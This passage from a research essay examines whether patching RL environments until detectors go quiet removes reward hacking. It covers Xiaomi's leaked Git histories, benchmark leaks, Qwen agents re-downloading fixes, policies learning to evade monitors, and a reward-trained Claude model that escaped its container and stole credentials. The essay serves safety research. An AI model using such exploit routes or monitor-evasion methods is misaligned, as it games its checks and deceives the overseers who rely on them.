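That is about 1.2 nats for the best of eight patches, 2.9 for the best of 50 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Many papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound, which can be far too high when there are few distinct outcomes. With two equally likely outcomes, their simplest example, the shift never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 nats, however large $n$ is. A detector that only passes or fails candidates is similar. With the 18% pass rate above and ties broken at random, choosing among eight candidates shifts the distribution by 0.9 nats, and no number of candidates can shift it by more than 1.7.

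This supports the view that patching is weak selection, and it fits the earlier result that extra independent candidates do no harm. But a shift of 1.2 nats can still have large effects. Beirami and colleagues prove a bound of $n/(n+1)$, which means the best of eight patches can outscore a fresh one up to eight times in nine. If 1% of a fixer's patches silence the detector without closing the exploit, the best of eight will be such a patch at most 7.7% of the time, since that is the chance that the eight include one. If 20% of the patches are like that, the ceiling is 83%. The developer reaches the ceiling only if these patches always get better detector scores than the others, but the calculation shows that weak selection protects mainly against failures that were already rare.

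The bound also assumes $n$ independent draws from one fixed distribution, but a fixer's proposals change after every report. A developer can account for this by adding up the bounds for each round. Choosing the best of eight proposals in each of twelve rounds shifts the outcome by at most 14.5 nats, compared with choosing at random among the same proposals.

Even that total omits what may be the largest influence, the fixer writing its proposals in response to the detector. Many loops ask for one patch at a time. For $n=1$ the formula gives zero, so by this measure a developer who accepts the fixer's only patch applies no selection, even if every patch only blocks the command in the detector's report. The best-of-$n$ bound therefore limits the harm from choosing among patches, but it doesn't cover the harm from writing them or what a policy later does in training with the exploits that remain.

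### What happened when researchers reused test sets

Machine learning researchers have long had a similar worry. They estimate a model's accuracy using a test set, which is made up of labelled examples kept out of training. In practice they reuse the same test set for years and use earlier scores to choose each new model, so the scores could come to reflect quirks of those examples.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts models designed before anyone sees the test set with models designed after seeing earlier results. For 1,000 models fixed in advance and 10,000 test examples, a standard bound puts every score within 2.3 percentage points of the model's true accuracy, with 95% confidence. The error can be much larger when each design can depend on earlier scores. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites an attack that inflates the score of the $k$-th model on $N$ examples by on the order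 of $\sqrt{k/N}$, which is about 32 points for the same numbers, ignoring constants.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) said this was already happening on Kaggle, a machine learning competition platform that scores submissions on a public part of the test set during a competition and on a private part afterward. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, including one with about 35,000 submissions. It found little sign of overfitting, and where overfitting may have occurred, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions mostly had very small test sets, one with 90 public examples, or public and private parts that were not random halves of the same data. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least about 10,000 test examples.

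*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes new test sets built for two heavily reused collections of labelled images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models ranked in almost the same order. If reuse had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most, because they had been tuned more. Instead, each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

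Later work mostly supports this. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed automated searches for training settings and found no loss from over-searching in about 60% of runs. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to compare choosing settings on a separate validation set with choosing them on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated scores by a statistically significant amount, but in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs it gained nothing, nearly always because both methods picked the same model. The ranking of model types barely changed. However, each run chose among 30 independent random settings, so the result is stronger evidence about resampling than about a search in which each attempt builds on the last.

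Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested the sequential case in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Their AI agents revised their training code for up to several hundred iterations in response to a validation score. On all eight datasets, performance on data the agents never saw kept pace with the validation score. This is the best evidence here for the weak-selection view, because the agents learned from each result and still found real improvements.

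In a second, less reassuring experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. Some tasks had smaller or mislabelled datasets that rewarded memorising. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. A fixer in a patching loop partly resembles the agents in both experiments. It isn't told to win by any means, and in the better loops an honest solver checks its work. But it reads the full transcript of the attack it has to stop, which is closer to having the validation examples than to receiving a score.

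Bertran and colleagues attribute the lack of overfitting in the first experiment to the brevity of successful strategies. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, a fresh agent given a description of 32 tokens (word fragments) and no access to the validation set matched or nearly matched the original. A strategy that short has little room for the quirks of thousands of examples, which take far more information to fit. This explanation does not carry over to patches, because a patch as short as "block `git show`" can stop a detector from firing while leaving the exploit in place.

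### Chance misses and systematic ones

If a classifier confuses wolves with huskies, a large random test set will contain some of both, and because every image is labelled, the errors will lower its measured accuracy whether or not anyone expected them. Reusing the test set can exploit only the chance makeup of the sample, and this effect shrinks as the sample grows. A hack agent has no labels to check against and reports only the exploits it manages to carry out. If it never tries slowing down the reference program on KernelBench, running it on ten times as many tasks won't expose that fault.

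The difference shows up when the developer repeats the test. In the earlier example, the detector passed 10% of faulty environments. If its errors on both faulty and sound environments are random and independent between runs, only 1% of the faulty environments and 81% of the sound ones pass both runs, so an environment that passes both is 90% likely to be sound. If the errors are fixed, as with a blind spot for certain faults, the second run repeats the first and the probability stays at 50%.

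Recht and colleagues separate these two kinds of error. They divide the drop in accuracy into adaptation to the old test set, systematic differences between the old and new images, and random sampling error. They attribute most of the drop to the systematic differences, even though they had followed the original procedure closely. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they could reproduce the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. Roelofs and colleagues likewise suggest that differences between the data people test on and the data they care about may be a more pressing problem than reuse. The studies that found reuse fairly harmless therefore also found that systematic gaps can be large, and a detector's blind spots are systematic gaps.

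Two other features of the test-set record don't transfer well to patching environments. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that a test is harder to overfit when each question has many possible answers. ImageNet has a thousand categories, but a detector usually gives one of only two verdicts on an attack. Several of these studies are also reassuring because they found that rankings survive, which is enough for a researcher choosing between two classifiers. But a developer deciding whether an environment is safe to train in needs an absolute measure of how exploitable it is, because a policy can do all its hacking through one remaining exploit.

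Xiaomi's hack agent kept finding new weaknesses when rerun on the cleaned environments, so its earlier misses were not all due to fixed blind spots. It had missed some exploits by chance or because it had no reason to try them while an easier one was open, and rerunning it was the right way to find them. Once the reruns stopped finding anything, another rerun could do little to distinguish an environment with no exploits from one with exploits that agent would never find.

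## What outside checks found after the detectors went quiet

Xiaomi released about 7,000 training tasks, including about 3,000 coding tasks, with its MiMo-V2.6 models. TechNode covered the models' launch in *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (22 September 2026). Xiaomi had repaired its environments until its hack agent found no exploits, so the release let outsiders look for exploits the agent had missed. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, then reported that two-thirds of the coding tasks still leaked through their Git history. How much this counts against relying on quiet detectors depends on whether Xiaomi ran its detectors on the leaky copies.

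### What Xiaomi's detectors covered

In early experiments, MiMo repeatedly passed repair tasks by obtaining the published fix. *MiMo-V2.6* gives five examples, all of which involved going outside the container. In one, the model installed a later release of the testing tool pytest and read its source code. In the others, it downloaded a file from the Astropy project, cloned a newer Matplotlib repository, read the history of a Django ticket, and looked for later versions of the documentation tool Sphinx.

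Xiaomi cut off network access to such sources and told the policy not to retrieve existing solutions. It also cleaned the containers. According to the report, it kept each task's Git history up to the commit where the task begins and removed the later commits, along with the branches, tags and other references that point to them. The hack agent started its rounds only after these changes. Xiaomi had given the agent examples of known exploits, such as recovering a solution from cached files or from a preinstalled copy of the project.

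After its hack agent stopped reporting exploits, Xiaomi kept auditing transcripts throughout training in case the policy discovered shortcuts the agent had missed, and it used the findings to make more repairs. Its grading model, which set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero, confirmed them in fewer than 2% of attempts, but that rate still allows up to 500 confirmed hacks in a single step, or 15,000 over thirty steps.

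The 2% figure covers only some exploits. The grader counted an attempt as a hack only if it depended on an external or leaked answer, so it did not count attempts that merely exploited a weak test. It also checked only groups that contained both passes and failures, so it would have missed a task where all sixteen attempts copied the fix, although the equal rewards in such a group would not have changed the policy. A subset of tasks with high pass rates used a different grading method, and *MiMo-V2.6* describes no correction for hacks there. In that subset, attempts that all pass can still earn different rewards, so training could in principle reinforce a copied fix.

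An exploit may also remain open without the policy using it. Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi trained MiMo on corrected versions of the model's own hacking attempts, in which the model reflects on the faulty reasoning and returns to the task as specified. That training and the explicit instructions could keep the hacking rate low even in an environment with many open exploits.

Xiaomi plots the share of environments found hackable in each round of cleanup and the share of training attempts with detected hacking. It used findings from both cleanup and training to choose further repairs, so neither curve independently measures how well the repairs worked.

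The report also describes an audit that comes closer to an independent check. Xiaomi reviewed its policies' code as a project maintainer would, comparing policies trained with and without the grading model. Under pressure to pass more tests, the policies trained without the grading model increasingly suppressed errors, relaxed validation and changed configuration in ways specific to the evaluation. None of this requires a leaked answer, so a count of copied solutions would have missed it.

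This gives the reading claim some support, because a detector for one kind of exploit can be quiet while other shortcuts become more common. It doesn't support the number claim, because Xiaomi did not train the same policy in unpatched environments, where the pressure to pass tests might have produced the same habits. The grading model also seems to have curbed those habits, since policies trained with it tended to make smaller changes that stayed within the request.

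Performance on other tasks suggests that the training taught real skills. During the run, MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of what its makers describe as original, long engineering tasks. A policy that had mainly learned to look up published fixes should have gained less on original tasks. In a test of training across several agent programs (the software that connects a model to its tools), the average score with three programs not used in training rose from about 50% to 66%. But these gains don't rule out a good deal of hacking as well.

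### Two-thirds of the released coding tasks

*RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) relays the finding that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released "had leaks on Git logs", and links to Vals AI's page on reward hacking in MiMo. The fraction almost certainly refers to the coding tasks, because two-thirds of all 7,000 tasks would be about 4,700, and only about 4,000 involve coding or cybersecurity. The rest are office work and web design. If so, about 2,000 coding tasks leak.

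CMLKevin and Sun do not describe how Vals AI checked the tasks, and they mention no reply from Xiaomi. They also have a stake in the problem, because the post proposes a team to audit environments for Chinese laboratories and invites donations. However, anyone with the released containers can easily verify the leak by listing the commits in each one and checking whether any are later than the task's starting point.

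A leak of this kind shows that the policy could have accessed the fix, but not that it did. In November 2025, about ten months before Xiaomi's release, NIST had already described agents on SWE-bench Verified finding later code by searching the Git history. Xiaomi's own list of repairs includes the same route. A short script could have found the leak in every affected task. It was therefore not the kind of hard-to-detect exploit that, under the Goodhart argument, would be expected to survive patching.

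### Different copies, failed cleanup or a blind spot

There are three possible explanations. The released copies may differ from the ones Xiaomi tested and trained in, the cleanup may have failed to close a route Xiaomi already knew about, or the detectors may have missed a leak in the copies they checked. Only the third would be evidence that detectors can go quiet while a leak remains undetected.

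If cleanup failed before the last round of testing, the detector also missed the leak, because the hack agent ran on leaky tasks and reported nothing. Failed cleanup is a separate explanation only if the leak appeared after testing, for instance because Xiaomi rebuilt the containers for release and left out a step.

Chance alone can't plausibly explain a miss on this scale. Suppose the hack agent ran on all 2,000 leaky tasks and had a probability $p$ of finding the leak in each one, independently. It would have reported nothing with probability

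$$(1-p)^{2000},$$

which is about 14% if $p$ is 0.1%, 5% if $p$ is 0.15%, and two in a billion if $p$ is 1%. An agent that looks for leaked solutions should find one in the Git log far more often than once in a thousand tries. A miss would therefore have to come from a systematic blind spot. For example, the agent's instructions may have steered it towards caches and installed packages, or it may not have regarded reading the project's history as an exploit.

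Xiaomi's other detectors would also have had to miss the leak. While building its coding tasks, Xiaomi had an agent attempt each one four times and searched the transcripts for shortcuts. For 2,000 leaky tasks, that would be 8,000 transcripts. During training, coding made up 68% of the tasks. If two-thirds of those had leaked, the fix would have been available in about 45% of all attempts, and a policy that used it one time in ten would have hacked in about 4.5% of attempts. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because the coding share includes competitive programming problems with no project history. Still, a confirmed rate below 2% means that the policy rarely used the leak, that the grader missed many of the copies, or that there was no leak.

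A difference between copies would explain all of this more simply. Poolside, a company that develops coding models, found such a difference in the public benchmark SWE-PolyBench in its audit *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. The benchmark's published containers no longer leaked the later commits, but the code for building them still had the fault, so rebuilding them would have restored the leak. Xiaomi's coding tasks came partly from public collections and licensed vendors, so build procedures may also have differed between groups of tasks.

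But this explanation may not cover every model Xiaomi trained. *MiMo-V2.6* describes training a smaller, nine-billion-parameter model on the released environments. If that experiment used the released files, at least this model was trained with the leak present, even if the two large models were not. Xiaomi reports no hacking rate for the smaller model.

The model's test scores don't show whether it used the leak. Reinforcement learning on the coding tasks raised its score from 61.1 to 66.2 on SWE-bench Verified, from 44.6 to 47.6 on SWE-bench Pro, and from 51.6 to 59.9 on Xiaomi's internal coding test. The largest gain was on the internal test, which follows the same distribution as the training tasks. Learning to read the Git history could explain this if the internal test has the same leak, but so could ordinary practice on similar tasks.

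An ordinary lapse would be consistent with what CMLKevin and Sun heard from employees of Chinese laboratories. They say that project leads want senior researchers to work on capabilities, that many think this problem isn't worth slowing development for, and that the laboratories typically assign too few people to it. They don't say whether this is true of Xiaomi.

On this evidence, a difference between the tested and released copies seems more likely than a blind spot shared by several detectors. Xiaomi could test this by running its original hack agent on the released tasks that leak. If the agent found the leak at once, the copies it had passed earlier were probably clean, but if it again reported nothing, the blind spot would be real. Xiaomi could also compare the released containers file by file with those from the main training run.

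If the copies differ, the case supports none of the three claims about patching, though it does show that a clean reading for one build of an environment may not apply to another. If the hack agent did run on the leaky tasks, the case strongly supports the reading claim, because the detector would have reported no leaks while about 2,000 were open. Even then, patching would not have made the detector less reliable on Git history, since it would have missed the leak before the first repair too. The share claim would hold by arithmetic, because repair had removed other exploits and left this one. The case would not support the number claim, because nothing suggests that Xiaomi's cleanup added the later commits.

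### The same leak in public benchmarks

The Git leak appears in several benchmarks built by different people. Users first reported it on SWE-bench Pro, and Poolside also found it in Multi-SWE-bench, in the build code for SWE-PolyBench, and to a lesser extent in SWE-bench Multilingual. In a transcript that Poolside published, an agent decided to look in the Git history for changes that might provide "a reference implementation", then searched every branch and tag for commits that mentioned the function it had to write.

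SWE-bench Multilingual shows how a repair can close one form of an exploit and leave another. Its builders removed the other branches from each repository but left tags, which are also references and may lead to the commit with the fix. A check that listed only branches would find nothing, but a single command that searches all references could still find the answer. Poolside doesn't suggest that the builders were patching against a detector, and they may simply have forgotten the tags, so this is only weak evidence that detectors cause incomplete repairs.

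Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro gives an idea of how much a leak can matter. The auditing model, as Rogero reported for MIRI, classed 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes as retrieved solutions. When Cursor sealed off the Git history and the web, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If every retrieved solution had depended on the leak, and if the audited attempts were the ones behind the 87.1%, the score would have fallen to about 32%:

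$$87.1\%\times(1-0.63)\approx 32\%.$$

The score fell 14 points instead of 55, so after sealing the model still passed most of the tasks on which it had previously looked up the answer. It may have solved them legitimately once it had to, or it may have used another exploit that the seal left open. The score can't distinguish between these possibilities, but a second audit of the sealed attempts could if the auditor looked for more than retrieved fixes.

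NIST mentions a similar experiment by Scale AI, which caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many of these benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. In both experiments, blocking a known way to cheat removed some undeserved successes. This supports the defence of patching, since the score after the block is probably closer to the model's real ability.

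Scale Labs, Scale's research group, released the second version of SWE-bench Pro in September 2026. It described this version as cleaner and harder to game, but acknowledged that benchmarks based on GitHub issues have "real limitations". One structural limitation is that the fixes are public, so removing a fix from the container still leaves copies elsewhere.

Audits have also found exploits that a script for known leaks would not catch. MIRI describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking the BrowseComp benchmark, then found the encoded answers online and decoded them. Anthropic documented two successes and sixteen failed attempts. METR found that in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of another test, MirrorCode, the same model tried to hack, using various methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. These hacks did not necessarily succeed,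 but they show the model searching well beyond the repository's history.

These audits don't show how patching changes the number or share of undetected exploits, because nobody had repaired the benchmarks until a detector flagged nothing, or counted their exploits before and after. The audits support only the general form of the reading claim, that a benchmark with no known problems may have large ones. They also give reason to doubt an assumption behind the Goodhart argument, that the exploits left in an environment are hard to detect. Many of the leaks that outsiders found were easy to detect, and had survived because nobody ran the check or because the check covered only part of the repository.

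### New routes during training

Longer training can lead a policy to find exploits that cleaning the container doesn't prevent. The technical report on Qwen3-Coder-Next (2026), a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a case. The team had applied the standard protections against leaked fixes by removing branches, tags and remotes (the stored addresses of online copies) from the repositories. Late in reinforcement learning, the policy began trying to restore what the team had removed, using `git remote add` to reconnect a repository to GitHub, or `git clone` and `curl` to download the history.

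The commands behind these routes were available before the protections were added, but a policy that can read the fix locally has little reason to download it. A check of the local repository before training could have correctly reported no later commits and still missed these routes, because the environment also includes the tools and whatever they can reach.

A developer who audited only the first few steps could have missed these attempts, which is a good reason to audit throughout training, as Xiaomi did.

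The Qwen case supports displacement, but only half of the number claim. After the team closed the local exploit, the policy turned to others, but the team detected these attempts in the transcripts. Zarov and colleagues saw much the same move to GitHub in OpenSWE. The Qwen team had no matching run without the protections, so some of the later attempts might have appeared anyway as the policy became more capable and tried more commands.

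*The Verification Horizon*, by the same team, makes a broader claim. It concludes, as quoted in Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, that reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched" but an inevitable result of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. This claim is about scorers in general, so individual patches may still remove real faults. The evidence from Qwen3-Coder-Next does not establish that reward hacking is inevitable, since it shows only that new attempts appeared in one training process.

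A more serious case of displacement occurred at OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents found a new channel days after the company had patched an earlier one. There was no unpatched run for comparison, so the case does not establish the number claim. It also has little bearing on the reading claim, because OpenAI had not been patching against a detector.

Public accounts of such episodes depend on what companies choose to disclose. Colville notes that neither China nor the United States has a comprehensive national rule requiring AI companies to disclose these incidents publicly, and that technical papers are among the few sources on Chinese laboratories. The papers describe agents using network access that their containers already allowed, and sometimes crashing internal systems. None reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured container. Perhaps no agent escaped this way, nobody noticed,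 or a company noticed and did not publish it. Outsiders could check Xiaomi's tasks for the Git leak only because the company had released them.

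## Whether training finds what the detectors miss

The recorded cases show that exploits were available, but they seldom show what a policy would have done under a different detector. Experiments can show this, because researchers who plant an exploit know which attempts use it. They can train the same model many times, with and without a monitor, and count the hacks that the monitor missed.

### Penalising one known exploit

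In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used 670 training runs to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in three environments with one exploit each. In the coding environment, the model can write an answer that replaces the function that tests it. In the medical environment, the model answers patients' questions and gets half credit for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis that the patient suggests. In the biography environment, detail counts twice as much as accuracy, so the model can raise its score by inventing facts. Wong and colleagues ran each set-up ten times, changing the order of the training data, and also trained the model in versions of the environments without the exploit. The study builds on *Steering RL Training*, by the same team, so the two are not independent evidence.

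The monitor was either a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, or an LLM judge, which is a larger language model that reads the answer. When the monitor flagged an attempt, the model being trained lost as much reward as a correct answer earns. Most of the monitored coding runs still ended in hacking, and in nearly all of those, hacks outnumbered correct answers. After training against the judge, the model solved slightly more problems than at the start, but far fewer than after training without the exploit. After training against the probe, it solved slightly fewer than at the start.

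A monitor's test results before training were a poor guide to how well it would work. In those tests, two of the judges, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, each flagged about 67% of hacks and raised false alarms on about 4% of other answers. But policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. In the biography environment, a probe that had caught 68% of hacks in testing caught only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

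### Random errors and systematic ones

To find out why, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that make random mistakes. They flipped a fixed share of the correct labels for the attempts to create monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy. The 70% and 90% versions matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy at suppressing hacking and at preserving the model's progress on the task.

Part of this result follows from simple averages. In the coding environment, code that compiles earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3.0, and the penalty is 3.0. When hacking took off, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. If a monitor has sensitivity $s$ and false alarm rate $f$, the average rewards are

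$$\text{hack: } 3.5-3.0\,s \qquad\qquad \text{honest attempt: } 1.55-3.0\,f.$$

Wong and colleagues give the result for the 90% monitor. The other rows below come from applying the same formula to the rates measured for the monitors before training.

| Monitor | Sensitivity | False alarms | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.50 | 1.55 |
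| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge (Qwen3 235B) | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The 90% monitor is the only one under which honest work earns clearly more reward than hacking. Its success could come from its higher sensitivity alone, so it does not cleanly test whether random errors are less harmful. The judge missed a third of the hacks, which its overall accuracy of 86% did not show.

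The 70% monitor is a better test. With that monitor, a hack earned on average twice as much as an honest attempt, while with the judge the two earned about the same. The judge should therefore have deterred hacking more than the monitor did, but it didn't. This is probably because the monitor misses hacks at random, which a policy can't learn to predict, whereas a policy can learn to produce the kind of hack that a judge habitually misses. If that halved the judge's sensitivity, a hack would earn about 2.5. In the three runs where Wong and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy, it fell by 43% over training, and judges not used in the training also became less accurate.

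### Stronger penalties and stronger evasion

A developer can give a monitor more influence by raising the penalty, flagging more attempts, or making the penalty grow with the monitor's suspicion score. Wong and colleagues measured this influence as the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 training steps. The greater the influence, the fewer runs ended in hacking (correlation −0.65). Light or infrequent penalties didn't stop hacking at all.

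Greater influence also correlated with more evasion of the probes, but more weakly (0.24 in magnitude). The strongest setting was a penalty that grew with suspicion and could reach twice the value of a correct answer. Under this setting, 40% of the runs collapsed, meaning the policy stopped trying to solve the problems and gave answers that the monitor did not flag.

Screening flagged attempts out of the update gives the policy less information about the monitor. It prevented the policy's activations from shifting away from the probe, but hacks that the probe had missed from the start still got through. Even with perfect labels, four of ten screened runs ended in hacking. The labels covered only successful hacks, so the update still included attempts that replaced the test function but failed, and attempts that replaced it but also solved the problem. A patch that kept answers from replacing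 the function would have made trying to replace it useless in all of these cases.

Wong and colleagues got much better results when they lowered the thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a more capable judge or, for probes, screening. In the medical environment, these changes cut the hacking rate by 22 or 23 percentage points, to about the level of training without the exploit. In the biography environment, the improved judge cut it by 86 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9.

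Removing the exploit still worked better than penalising it. In the biography environment, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported was 11% after unmonitored training, 32% with the best judge, and 49% when the score weighted detail and accuracy equally, which removed the exploit. Wong and colleagues conclude that monitoring is no substitute for careful environment design. Their evidence comes from one small model and from exploits they knew in advance, and a larger model might evade monitors in more sophisticated ways.

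### Monitoring without the reasoning

Qwen3-4B answered without written reasoning in these experiments, so it could evade monitors only through its answers and activations. Models that reason in writing can also learn to obscure their reasoning, as Bowen Baker and colleagues reported in March 2025.

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, measured how much a monitor depends on that reasoning. Their dataset covers 331 command-line environments and 3,632 transcripts in which one of three frontier models, told to look for exploits, hacked the task. These appear to be the same hacks that the judge in Zhong and colleagues' audit confirmed. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious these transcripts and 2,352 honest ones were. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the honest transcripts, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the hacks when it could read everything, 62% when the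 reasoning was rewritten to remove any mention of hacking, and 44% when it could read only the commands and their output.

Across the whole dataset, that means missed hacks rise from about 640 to about 2,030. A standard summary measure, the probability that a random hack looks more suspicious than a random honest attempt, fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. A developer relying on that measure would hardly notice that misses had more than tripled.

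In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, a loss of this size would make hacking more rewarding than an honest attempt. With 5% false alarms, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 1.40. A hack earns 1.03 if the monitor catches 82% of hacks and 2.18 if it catches 44%. The rewards are equal when the monitor catches 70%.

However, *Terminal Wrench* removed the reasoning deliberately, so its figures show how much a monitor would lose if training made a model's reasoning uninformative, but not how often training does that. The attacking models were also told to hack, so they had no reason to be vague about it. A policy that comes across an exploit in training may be less explicit, in which case even 82% is too optimistic.

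### From practised exploits to new ones

An exploit that detectors miss does harm only if the model being trained finds it. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tests whether training on some exploits helps a model find others. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed scorer, and a secure scorer checks whether the code works. The group fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the types, then tested them on the other 13.

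When EleutherAI told the fine-tuned models to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the unseen types. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B fell below 5%. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, and it enabled them to find only a few new ones.

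A policy that has learned to hack through one open exploit may use others that look nothing like it, including some that the detectors missed. But if a policy learns to hack from easy exploits, closing them should also reduce its use of the hard ones that stay open. That would be the opposite of the number claim. EleutherAI says it wants to study the effect of removing only the easy exploits.

The fine-tuning result may also overstate what happens in reinforcement learning. EleutherAI first tried to produce hacking through reinforcement learning with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, and mostly failed unless it told them to hack. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure scores, its measure of hacking, grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of that gap came from genuine but buggy solutions that passed weak tests. An exploit can therefore go mostly unused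 through a whole training run, even when the problem descriptions contain hints about it.

Wong and colleagues saw the opposite outcome in coding runs with a model from the same Qwen 3 family, where every unmonitored run on the standard problems ended in hacking. One obvious difference is that their task description named the test function and the model only had to redefine it to cheat, whereas EleutherAI's exploits ranged from trivial to difficult. How easily a model can find an exploit by chance probably matters more than how many exploits are available.

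### What rewarded hacking does to a model

An undetected exploit may do harm beyond the environment that contains it. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a large Claude model, which they call Hacker-Opus, on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew were hackable. They considered this a plausible stand-in for a real training run at a company that had put little effort into preventing hacks.

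Hacker-Opus learned to hack its training environments, then misbehaved in much more serious tests. In simulated cybersecurity evaluations, including one that copied the Hugging Face incident, it broke out of its container, stole credentials, and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and gave advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. The checkpoint it was trained from never carried out unauthorised attacks.

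Hacker-Opus appeared aligned unless there was a clear grader and a harmful option that would raise its score. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model refused a normal user's request for help with a terrorist plot, but would do such things once a prompt said that the answer would be graded and a grader was in plain view. An earlier Anthropic study had reported a broader effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, summarise it as finding that models that discovered hacks in coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tasks.

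Astral Codex Ten considers the narrower pattern potentially very good news, because the damage would stay within tasks that resemble tests. This is less reassuring for models that work on software, where test suites and automated reviews look a lot like graders. The pattern also makes the damage hard to discover, and Qi and colleagues say that ordinary behavioural tests of alignment would hardly have revealed it. A developer whose detectors had missed an exploit therefore could not count on those tests to expose the consequences.

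Hacker-Opus is better evidence about the harm from leaving environments unpatched than about the harm from patching them imperfectly. Its environments were all hackable, and Qi and colleagues condition their conclusion on a high rate of hacking. A policy trained in well-patched environments would be rewarded for hacking far less often, and this result doesn't show how rare those rewards must be to be harmless. Comparing the model with its starting point also can't separate the effect of hacking from the effect of so much additional reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues call the link to the recent incidents tentative.

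### From penalties to patches

Penalizing exploits during training rewards the policy for disguising them. Patching an environment before training does not, so neither the disguises that policies learned in these experiments nor the trade-off between suppressing hacks and teaching evasion should carry over to environments repaired this way. The trade-off arises because the monitor's verdict could affect the policy's reward on any of the 102,400 attempts in a coding run.

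Patching during training, as Xiaomi did after its audits, is an intermediate case. A sound patch stops both open and disguised hacks from earning reward in later attempts. But if a patch blocks only the recognisable form, the disguised form still earns reward, and the policy is then under much the same pressure as with a penalty.

The finding about systematic errors should carry over to patching environments. In the runs against probes, the policy first adopted hacks that the probe had misclassified from the start, and it learned to shift its activations only after hacking had become its main behaviour. A detector's existing errors also determine which exploits survive repeated patching. The comparison is loose because all the policy's hacks in a given environment used the same exploit, which one patch could have closed.

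The sensitivity figures carry over less directly, and here patching has an advantage. A penalty has to catch most uses of an exploit, but a developer who means to patch it has to catch it only once. If a monitor with 44% sensitivity errs at random, the chance that it misses ten uses of the same exploit is

$$(1-0.44)^{10}\approx 0.3\%.$$

If the monitor classifies that exploit as honest work every time, more transcripts won't help. *Terminal Wrench* suggests that some misses are like this. When Bercovich and colleagues rewrote the reasoning, detection was worst for the exploits closest to legitimate work, such as a trivially simple method that happens to pass.

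When Wong and colleagues used easier problems in coding runs without a monitor, six of ten runs ended in hacking instead of all ten, and hacking took hold about 70 steps later on average. The policy seems less likely to learn an exploit when it often succeeds honestly. This result doesn't involve monitors, so it should also apply to patched environments. An exploit that patching leaves open is therefore likely to do the most damage in tasks the policy can rarely solve, and a developer with limited time could start repairs there.

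The results from EleutherAI and Hacker-Opus also don't depend on a penalty. An undetected exploit in a patched environment earns full reward, as the exploits did for Hacker-Opus. But the effect may be smaller in a patched environment, which should offer fewer exploits to practise on.

### Repair loops with an outside measure

Two studies have run the patching loop and tested the result with attackers that took no part in it. Zhong and colleagues collected exploits that other teams had published, some found by people and some by models trained with reinforcement learning, and told a stronger model to carry them out on the repaired environments. On KernelBench, the success rate of these exploits fell from 62% to zero. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, it fell only from 50% to 39%, while the same model's success rate without hints fell from 39% to 17%. The repairs there helped less against the published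 exploits than the unhinted attacks alone would suggest.

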